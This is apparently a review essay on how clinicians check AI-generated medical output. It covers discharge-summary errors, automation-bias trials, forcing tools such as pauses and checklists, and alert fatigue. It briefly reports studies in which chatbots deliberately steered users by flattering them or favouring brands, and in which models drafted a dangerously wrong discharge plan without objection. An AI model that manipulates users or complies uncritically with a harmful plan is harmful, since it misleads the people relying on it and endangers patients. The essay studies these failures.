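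Most of what a reviewer reads is correct, but the error rate depends on whether one counts sentences or whole summaries. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research that found invented statements in about 1.5% of nearly 13,000 sentences. If such errors were independent, 45% of 40-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported inaccuracies in 20%, omissions in 25%, and invented information in only 2%. A doctor could therefore see a faulty summary every few patients even though almost every line is correct.

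The system may also know more about medicine than the reviewer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, cite evaluations in which language models outperformed clinicians on several diagnostic and treatment tasks. The doctor's advantage in checking the metformin line is that she knows the patient. A doctor who has just met the patient lacks that advantage and may also welcome a draft most. April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge.

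Finally, the reviewer may never learn that the dose was wrong. The man with the painful foot kept returning, so his doctor had several chances to notice the mistake, but the woman goes back to a family doctor who has little reason to doubt the summary. Even doctors who see results can misread them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients.

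### The cost of checking

The doctor could catch the wrong dose by opening the medication chart. Whether people make such checks depends partly on the effort involved, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The experiments measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

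The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but had no detectable effect in the easy and medium ones. The route saves hardly any work in an easy maze, which takes little effort to solve alone, but in a hard maze tracing a route is much easier than finding one.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants relied on wrong suggestions about as much as those who saw no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. In another of the experiments, overreliance fell when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

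Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking a line is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the line is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* is the harm from missing it and *c* is the cost of checking. In most of the maze experiments, *p* was 0.2. If only 1.5% of the lines in a summary are wrong, checking one brings about a thirteenth of the benefit, unless an error does more harm.

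The draft does explain the metformin dose, but the doctor would have to search the same record to check either the explanation or the dose. A link to the source would make this easier, and Small's team later worked with the software's supplier to add links. However, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that professionals may not have time to open cited sources. It tests whether 14 models can put supporting quotations next to their answers to clinical questions. A quotation from the medication chart would immediately show the doctor that the dose was wrong, but one from the second-day note about a possible increase might seem to confirm it.

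Doctors may also underestimate how long checking takes. In the Stanford pilot, they thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but according to time logs it saved at most three. The researchers think that revising and checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. If careful checking uses up most of the time saved, doctors may save the ten minutes a hospital expects only by checking less carefully.

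### Why a model's alternatives may repeat its error

Asking the AI system for alternatives would take less effort, but it would generate them from the same record and learned associations as its first answer. Whatever led it to rate the right answer as unlikely the first time may also keep that answer off its list of alternatives.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis half the time. If it has an even chance on every case, five independent attempts will include the right diagnosis in 97% of cases (1 − 0.5⁵). If it always gets the same half of the cases right, five attempts will still include the right diagnosis in only 50%.

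In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) had four models repeatedly list up to seven diagnoses for each of 302 published cases. After each attempt, they counted how many diagnoses from a human-written list had appeared so far, giving no credit for repeats. The model and settings that did best on the first attempt did not cover the most listed diagnoses after five. Accuracy on single answers is therefore an unreliable guide to which system will supply the most useful alternatives.

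Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 models on clinical cases. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But every one of them, including GPT-5, gave an inadequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. *CLIMB* (2026), which tested models on patients with two equally severe conditions, found a related weakness in the newer GPT-5.6. The model identified the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other, even though it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

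The same misleading details can also cause errors in both a model's output and its reviewer's judgment. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT the cases from five experiments designed to bias 265 residents. One patient with stomach cancer took painkillers that can cause ulcers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Distracting details like these, or descriptions of a patient's disruptive behaviour, lowered the residents' accuracy by 12 percentage points and ChatGPT 4.0's by 21. Earlier exposure to a similar-looking disease lowered the residents' accuracy by 15 points but didn't affect ChatGPT's. The model might therefore have helped residents avoid availability bias, but it was prone to the same errors when the case itself was misleading.

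That result comes from an old model and only 42 cases, but newer models are also sensitive to how a case is told. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 11 models on retellings of 1,000 examination cases. For one case, eight models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the facts were given in clinical language, and eight chose Lewy body dementia when the same facts were given in a voice that reflected the patient's culture. Larger models were more accurate, but no less affected by the change of voice.

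Sometimes the error starts with the user. Handler and colleagues asked five models for discharge notes sending a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis home on oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the plan without question. A doctor who had made that mistake in practice would then have been reviewing a competent write-up of it.

A second model is not a fully independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges of other models' answers, found about as much correlation between models from different developers as between models from the same one. Software that looks for contradictions can also fail. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that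 internally consistent shared errors leave no contradictions to find. The metformin line is internally consistent because the false reason fits the wrong dose. To expose the error, someone needs a source that doesn't depend on the draft, such as the medication chart or the patient.

### Four tools and one wrong dose

A pause gives the doctor time to reread the draft. Rereading would probably expose a dose of 10,000 mg, but 1,000 mg might not stand out because it is an ordinary dose of metformin. The doctor might remember the patient's kidney problem, or use the time to open the chart. Rereading alone would not reveal what the patient had actually been taking.

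A process checklist might include the questions "What else could this be?" and "Was I comprehensive?" The first makes little sense for a dose. The second might send a conscientious doctor back to the record, but it doesn't draw attention to the metformin line over the other 39. If the doctor does wonder why the dose went up, the draft already gives a reason.

A content checklist could include the item "compare every dose with the medication chart". This would expose the error even if the reviewer knew nothing about metformin, but not if the chart itself were wrong. The check could also miss a misleading omission. One summary in the Stanford pilot recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were preventive, for an unrelated condition. A doctor who has ticked off every dose may feel surer of the rest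 of the summary, just as the Berlin students were more confident with an incomplete list.

In structured reflection, the doctor would treat "increased because of worsening diabetes control" as a hypothesis. The second-day note supports it, and the poor kidney function counts against it. Under "expected but absent", the doctor could list a recent blood test showing worse control and a new prescription. Looking for either would expose the false reason, and probably the wrong dose as well.

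But the doctor has to know that a blood test normally comes before such an increase, and has to pick this line to reflect on, since reflecting on all 40 would take far too long. The AI system could fill in the table more quickly, but it might repeat the original error.

### Predictions

Researchers could test these expectations by altering doses in real discharge summaries, making some implausible and others ordinary but wrong for the patient. They would randomly assign clinicians to one of the tools or to normal review, give everyone access to the records, and count misses and false alarms. The prediction for process checklists below assumes that a compulsory step adds little by itself. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, fits that assumption, since it found no detectable benefit from requiring a typed response over a plain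 warning.

| Tool | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Reviewers miss fewer implausible doses, but miss fewer plausible ones only if they use the time to open the chart | Reviewers who never open the chart also miss fewer plausible wrong doses |
| Process checklist | Reviewers miss as many wrong doses as they do with a pause of the same length | Reviewers miss clearly fewer than with the pause |
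| Content checklist | Reviewers miss fewer wrong doses even if they know little about the drug, but as many errors of kinds not on the list | Only reviewers who know the drug improve, or misses fall equally for unlisted errors |
| Structured reflection | Reviewers who know the drug well miss fewer wrong doses, and the benefit shrinks if the AI system fills in the table | Reviewers improve equally whatever they know, or whoever fills in the table |

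## Trials of forcing tools on people who receive AI advice

Researchers have tried several ways of making people think harder about AI advice. Most of the trials test a single diagnosis or choice rather than a long draft like the discharge summary, but they measure how people respond when the AI is wrong.

### The cost of flawed advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half the doctors got sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half got recommendations with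 deliberate errors in three. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

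These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group averaged about 62% on the other three, on either measure.

Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have scored higher than 62% without it. If doctors without AI would also have scored 62% on those cases, then the doctors given wrong advice lost only the help that sound advice would have provided. If they would have scored 80%, the wrong advice led them away from answers they could have reached. The difference matters for forcing tools because a pause can recover only answers the doctor was able to work out. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped.

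Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which the accuracy of 223 health professionals fell significantly below baseline when the AI was wrong.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put errors in three of the recommendations.

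One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also got a nudge, a cue that steers people without forcing them. This group was first told how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. Each recommendation then came with a numerical confidence rating and a coloured light, both based on the average rating from three language models. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, defines the planned colours. Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green that all three models were fully confident.

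Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the true benefit could be slight or large.

It is less clear that the nudge made doctors more watchful. Watchful doctors would check the advice more carefully whatever the colour of the light, but some doctors might treat the light as a second opinion, checking the red cases and relaxing over the green ones. The statement about ChatGPT's general accuracy could only encourage caution in every case, whereas the light gave doctors information about each case. Since the same doctors received both, the trial can't separate their effects. The light seems the more likely cause, because general warnings have done little in other trials, while tools that supplied missing information have sometimes helped a lot. A good test would be to put a green light next to planted errors.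 Watchful doctors should catch more of those errors than doctors with no light, and doctors who rely on the light should catch fewer.

If the light works as a second opinion, its value depends on how independent the three models are. The registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. This overlap may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers wrote the errors, and even GPT-5.1 might give a low rating to a mistake it hadn't made. The three models would be less likely to flag a mistake that GPT-5.1 had made itself, since models often share errors.

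The gain of 7.6 points is also an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, doctors improved by about 15 points on those. If it was the same on every case, doctors improved just as much where the advice was sound, perhaps because they were more willing to adopt it when they saw a green light. That would be useful, but it would come from relying on AI more rather than checking it better. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across colours, and Qazi and colleagues have promised to release the participants' data on publication, so other researchers should be able to find out where the gain came from.

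### Forcing designs in a meal-planning task

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought true cognitive forcing from medicine to AI advice, unlike the traffic light, which doctors could ignore. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely weigh each suggestion an AI system makes, and instead form a general view of how good the system is and then follow it or don't. An explanation can make this worse if people take its presence as a sign of competence. The team therefore looked for designs that would make people engage with each suggestion.

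The 199 participants, recruited online, saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates, choosing each time from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it wrongly picked the ingredient second highest in carbohydrates. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so participants who studied the picture had a fair chance of noticing the error.

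Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation of it straight away, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs held the suggestion back:

- On demand: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
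- Wait: participants looked at a message about the AI processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The averages for picking the right ingredient to replace were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

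Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference among the three designs. But when the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the suggestion.

Forcing also made no real difference to accuracy across all the meals. The figures in the table imply why. When the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once must have been correct about 72% of the time, and people using a forcing design about 67%. The gap is only a rough estimate and could be chance. Taken at face value, though, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the two balance when

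19*p* = 5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/24 ≈ 21%

The simulated AI was wrong about 25% of the time, just above that threshold. If a system were wrong in only 20 of 1,000 suggestions, forcing would, at the same rates, lead to about 4 more correct answers among those 20 and 49 fewer among the other 980. It would be worth using only if missing an error did about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a sound suggestion. People might behave differently when errors are that rare, but a forcing tool that helps in an experiment with frequent errors could still do more harm than good at work.

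Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences were not statistically significant. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation, in which participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who catch a system making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may partly reflect the errors they noticed rather than the effort they had to make. Either way, users' opinions are a poor guide to which design works, as they were with the SLOW tool.

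The benefit of forcing also varied with how much people enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who spotted the right ingredient rose by 21 points among those high in this trait and 17 points among those low in it. The share who also found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the second increase could be chance. The designs seem to have got both groups to look at the picture again, but people still had to find a replacement without help.

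In the 2025 trial, the Pakistani doctors saw ChatGPT's advice only if they chose to open it, which is similar to the on-demand design. The planted errors still lowered their scores.

Sander de Jong and colleagues later tried withholding part of the explanation instead of the suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant to make people think by leaving gaps for them to fill. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort.

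### Questions about an AI system's plan

An AI agent often writes a plan that the user must approve before the agent acts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing tools for this approval step with 214 people online. Participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each, they saw an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one left out an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

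Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, completed their forcing exercise and then rated them again. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- Assumptions: choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in order to include it.
- What if: name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both exercises, one after the other.
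- Neither: click "Proceed".

The assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding, but participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. Doing both exercises may not have helped, and may even have been harmful.

A possible explanation is that the two exercises require different comparisons. To say what a step assumes, people have to compare it with the task they were given, much as a doctor using structured reflection asks what should be true if a diagnosis is right. But they can describe what would happen if a step failed without asking whether the step belongs in the plan. The assumptions exercise also offered a list of possible answers, although participants could write their own. Some of the exercise's benefit may have come from what was on the list, as with a content checklist.

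Both exercises start from a step that is already in the plan, so they seem poorly suited to finding a missing step. The experiment can't confirm this because each kind of error appeared in a different task.

### Biased recommendations and manipulative chatbots

Forcing has failed in at least one study, which Shrika Vejandla and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI system. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

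A biased recommendation may contain no visible error. In the meal-planning task, people could see from the picture that the AI was wrong. But a system that exaggerates the danger from one group of patients can give a defensible answer about each of them, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. A reviewer who pauses to think hard about a single patient could still see no reason to object.

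An earlier experiment on the same kind of decision had more success by changing the advice itself. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave only a descriptive flag, participants had to choose the action themselves, with no extra step to complete, and the bias did not carry over.

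Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a forced response with a plain warning in a study of manipulative chatbots. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by favouring a brand or flattering them. With no protection, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure, so the study doesn't show that typing a response did harm. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect, with or without a typed response.

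Like the traffic light, the warning showed people where a problem was, but few seem to have recognised the problem themselves. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The warning may have made them less willing to follow the chatbot in general. The same reaction in a reviewer would reduce misses but could also increase false alarms.

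### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The update design in the meal-planning task has people answer before the AI can influence them, whereas most other forcing tools try to make people doubt an answer that is already in front of them. Any disagreement between the reviewer's answer and the AI's then shows which cases need a closer look.

Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people make better decisions when they see an AI recommendation only after deciding for themselves. A randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), does not support this. In the trial, 70 clinicians saw an assessment from a version of GPT customised for collaboration either before or after making their own. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two assessments agreed and disagreed.

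Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources alone, according to a summary of the trial by Everett, Bunning and Chen. Another account, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports gains over conventional resources of 9.9 points with the AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points with the AI second (4.0 to 9.6). The difference of 3.0 points between the two orders could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

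An average score is a poor test of whether judging first protects people from bad advice, because clinicians who rely on an AI that is usually right will score well. The protection would appear in the cases the AI gets wrong, so researchers would need to plant errors in the AI's advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, and compare judging first with seeing the advice first on those cases.

The AI's opinion was also not independent when it went second. In a sample of 58 cases described in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Although instructed to reason independently, the AI apparently anchored on what the clinician had written. A clinician who had missed the diagnosis could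 then have received agreement instead of a correction. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before the clinician submits theirs and showing it afterwards.

Forming a judgment first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it when they should. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students became more accurate and those of 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced didn't indicate that the influence was bad. No group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, and some students might have changed their minds anyway.

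A disagreement between a doctor and an AI system is a reason to check the case, but it doesn't show which of them is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who judges each case before seeing the AI's answer gets 50 of those 100 right, but gets 180 of the other 900 wrong. Only one of them is right in 230 cases, and in 78% of those it is the AI. A doctor who always kept their own answer would be right in 770 cases, and one who always deferred would be right in 900. To reach 950, the doctor would have to check at least those 230 cases and resolve every one correctly. That is far less work than checking all 1,000, but the doctor must also diagnose every case unaided first. And if the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, perhaps because the same detail misled them both, there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

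A doctor who judged everything in a discharge summary before seeing the AI's draft would have to write the summary herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. She could instead judge only the facts where an error would be most dangerous. For example, she might enter the dose of each important medicine from the chart before opening the draft, and software could then highlight any line that differs. If she entered 500 mg of metformin twice a day and the draft listed 1,000 mg, the difference would be highlighted even if the draft included a reason for it. This works only for facts that someone has chosen in advance, like the items on a content checklist, and only if she keeps looking at the chart. After a hundred summaries in which every dose matched, she might start to enter the doses from memory, or type whatever makes the draft open.

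## How responses to repeated alerts and checklists change in hospitals

The diagnostic trials give little evidence on whether a doctor would still look at the medication chart after a hundred summaries in which every dose matched, because most of them took a single session. A few tested people again later, after a week in the Brazilian trial of disease training, one to three weeks in Kuhn's study of reflection, and more than three weeks in Sherbino's test of forcing strategies. Those later tests show whether people remember a lesson, but none of these trials tested people after weeks of using a tool every day. The Iowa trial of printed cards ran for about three years, but the doctors who read the cards saw fewer than eight patients each on average. The time-out pilots lasted for months but mainly showed how seldom clinicians used the tool.

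Research on debiasing outside medicine has the same gap. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that retested people at least two weeks after training, and 11 of those used games or videos. Most of the games still had an effect at the later test. In one experiment, 12 weeks after training, a game still reduced people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, while a training video no longer did. But only one of the 12 studies checked whether the training carried over to other situations, and the delay again tested whether people remembered the training rather than whether they could keep applying it during sustained work.

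The closest long-term evidence comes from alerts, the messages that health-record software shows doctors about problems such as a drug interaction or an overdue test. The software logs every response, so researchers can follow the same doctors for months or years. The comparison is imperfect because an alert usually proposes a specific action, whereas a forcing tool is meant to make people think. But both depend on people continuing to take a familiar prompt seriously.

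### Three causes of a falling response

Hospitals tend to call any weak response to alerts "alert fatigue", but it can have at least three causes. One is habituation, where repetition itself weakens the response, however useful the prompt is. Another is overload, where doctors face too many demands at once to sort the important prompts from the rest. Doctors may also reasonably give a prompt less time once they learn that it is rarely informative. The inequality in the section on checking a model's output describes this last case, since a check is worth less when the chance of finding an error is small.

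The causes call for different remedies, and in principle different data would reveal them:

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Change that should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response falls with each exposure to the same prompt, even if workload and usefulness stay constant | A break, or a prompt that looks different |
| Overload | Response falls when more prompts compete for attention, including prompts the doctor has never seen before | Fewer prompts or less work at the same moment |
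| Reasonable lowering of attention | Response follows the share of prompts that prove useful, and differs between useful and useless types | More accurate prompts, once doctors have noticed the improvement |

In practice, it is hard to tell whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded or because they reasonably pay less attention to alerts that are rarely useful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The remaining alerts were both fewer and more useful, so pharmacists may have overridden a smaller share because they were less overloaded or because they had more reason to pay attention. The rate could also have fallen without any change in behaviour, because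 the hospital had removed the alerts that pharmacists were most likely to override.

There is also evidence that messages from public health agencies overload health workers. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. That would lower a 50% chance of remembering it to 37%.

### An alert that faded over 36 weeks

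Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks as software alerted them to patients who might suit an ongoing clinical trial. The doctors received 907 alerts and at first responded to about 50%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. By the end, the response rate had fallen to between 30% and 40%.

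Accounts differ on how fast the response rate fell. Embi and Leonard's abstract gives a decline of 2.7% per "time period". Ancker and colleagues describe this as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare and Health Data Management's *Study* both give the period as two weeks. These accounts also don't make clear whether the rate fell by 2.7 percentage points each period or by 2.7% of its current level.

Only one combination fits the results. Thirty-six weeks contain 18 two-week periods, and a relative decline of 2.7% in each gives

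50% × 0.973¹⁸ ≈ 31%

The response rate fell by 2.7% of its current value every two weeks. Other interpretations of the 2.7% figure don't fit the final response rate. A loss of 2.7 percentage points every two weeks would have left a response rate of about 1%, and the same loss every week would have brought it to zero just after the halfway point. A relative decline of 2.7% every week would have left 19%. The statistical method, Poisson regression, also normally estimates relative changes.

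Health Data Management reports that the decline levelled off, with a response rate of 35% in the final week. The levelling off is hard to confirm because 907 alerts spread evenly over the study would be only about 50 per period, and chance alone could easily move a rate based on so few alerts by ten percentage points.

The same figures make habituation to this particular alert a less obvious explanation. Each doctor saw it about five times on average, or once every seven weeks, though some must have seen it more often and most were probably seeing other alerts too. A person who checks AI output could see the same prompt five times in a single morning.

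Referrals to the trial fell much further than responses, from about 33% to 9%. Doctors may have kept answering the alert but stopped acting on it, or they may have already referred most of the suitable patients, leaving fewer to refer after later alerts. Either way, the response rate alone overstates how effective the alert still was.

### Repeated alerts and new ones

Ancker and colleagues studied alerts on a much larger scale, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

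Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Seeing more patients did not lower acceptance. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in a clinician's share of repeated reminders.

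The researchers count repeated reminders as a form of overload, since clinicians have to dismiss them. But they also fit the third cause, because a second copy seldom contains anything new. Clinicians overrode 88% of later copies when they had overridden the first, and 52% when they had accepted it. A clinician who had a good reason to decline a test may well have the same reason three months later.

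If habituation were the main cause, a new reminder should work well at first and then become less effective. Six reminders introduced during the study ran long enough to test this. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then fell, which could be because more of those patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the flu season. Two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

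This evidence against habituation is not strong, because six reminders are few and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. If they had become habituated to reminders in general, they might have ignored a new one from its first day, in which case their response to it would not have started high and then declined.

### A steady alert that later lost its effect

A longer study supports that possibility. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) tracked one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 41 months. The alert, which did not interrupt doctors' work, appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. Doctors could respond by recording a diagnosis, opening guidance or confirming that they had dealt with the problem.

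For about the first 16 months, doctors responded to the depression alert 50% to 60% of the time, with little change. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months. The fall began before a major software upgrade and the pandemic, so neither can have started it.

The number of alerts a doctor had seen recently affected responses more than the number of competing alerts at the same visit. After adjustment for differences between doctors and patients, doctors who had seen fewer than 125 alerts of any kind in the previous 90 days had a 39% chance of responding. The chance was 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333, 32% for those who had seen 334 to 720, and 20% for those who had seen more than 720. Having three or more competing alerts at the same visit lowered the chance from 35% to 30%.

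Seven hundred and twenty alerts in 90 days is eight a day, far fewer than the hundreds of outputs an AI reviewer might check. The comparison is loose, though, because an alert appears beside a patient's record, while an output needs a decision.

The gradual fall suggests that doctors carried something over from one visit to the next, which overload within a visit can't explain. They may have become habituated to alerts in general, or learned that the newer ones were seldom worth reading and assumed the same of the depression alert. If so, doctors paid less attention to a useful alert because of the other alerts they saw. The study was observational, though, and doctors who see many alerts may differ from other doctors in ways that the adjustment missed.

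Other details suggest that doctors were still using some judgment. They responded more often when the depression score was higher, and less often when the patient already had a diagnosis of depression. Psychiatrists had an 8% chance of responding, compared with 35% for internists. Their low rate probably reflects expertise and not fatigue, since psychiatrists rarely need an alert to recognize possible depression. Ancker and colleagues found a similar contrast in New York, where nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians did. They suggest that nurses have less training in pharmacology, in which case they may have learned more from the alerts.

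### Measuring alert fatigue

A low response rate is therefore a poor measure of fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a better one. Only one review defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most counted alerts, acceptances or overrides, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

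As an invented example, suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter. At first they respond to 80 of the important alerts and 420 of the other 900, for a response rate of 50%. A year later, they respond to only 350 of 1,000 alerts, or 35%. If they have become better at ignoring useless alerts, they might still respond to 80 of the important ones and 270 of the rest. If they have become less attentive to all alerts, they might respond to 56 important ones and 294 of the rest, which would raise the number of important alerts they miss from 20 to 44.

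Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Comparing types of alert may also help identify fatigue, because doctors who have stopped reading alerts should override every type at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, doctors made the most inappropriate overrides on drug-interaction alerts but did not override those alerts most often. Doctors may simply have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case stating the danger more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

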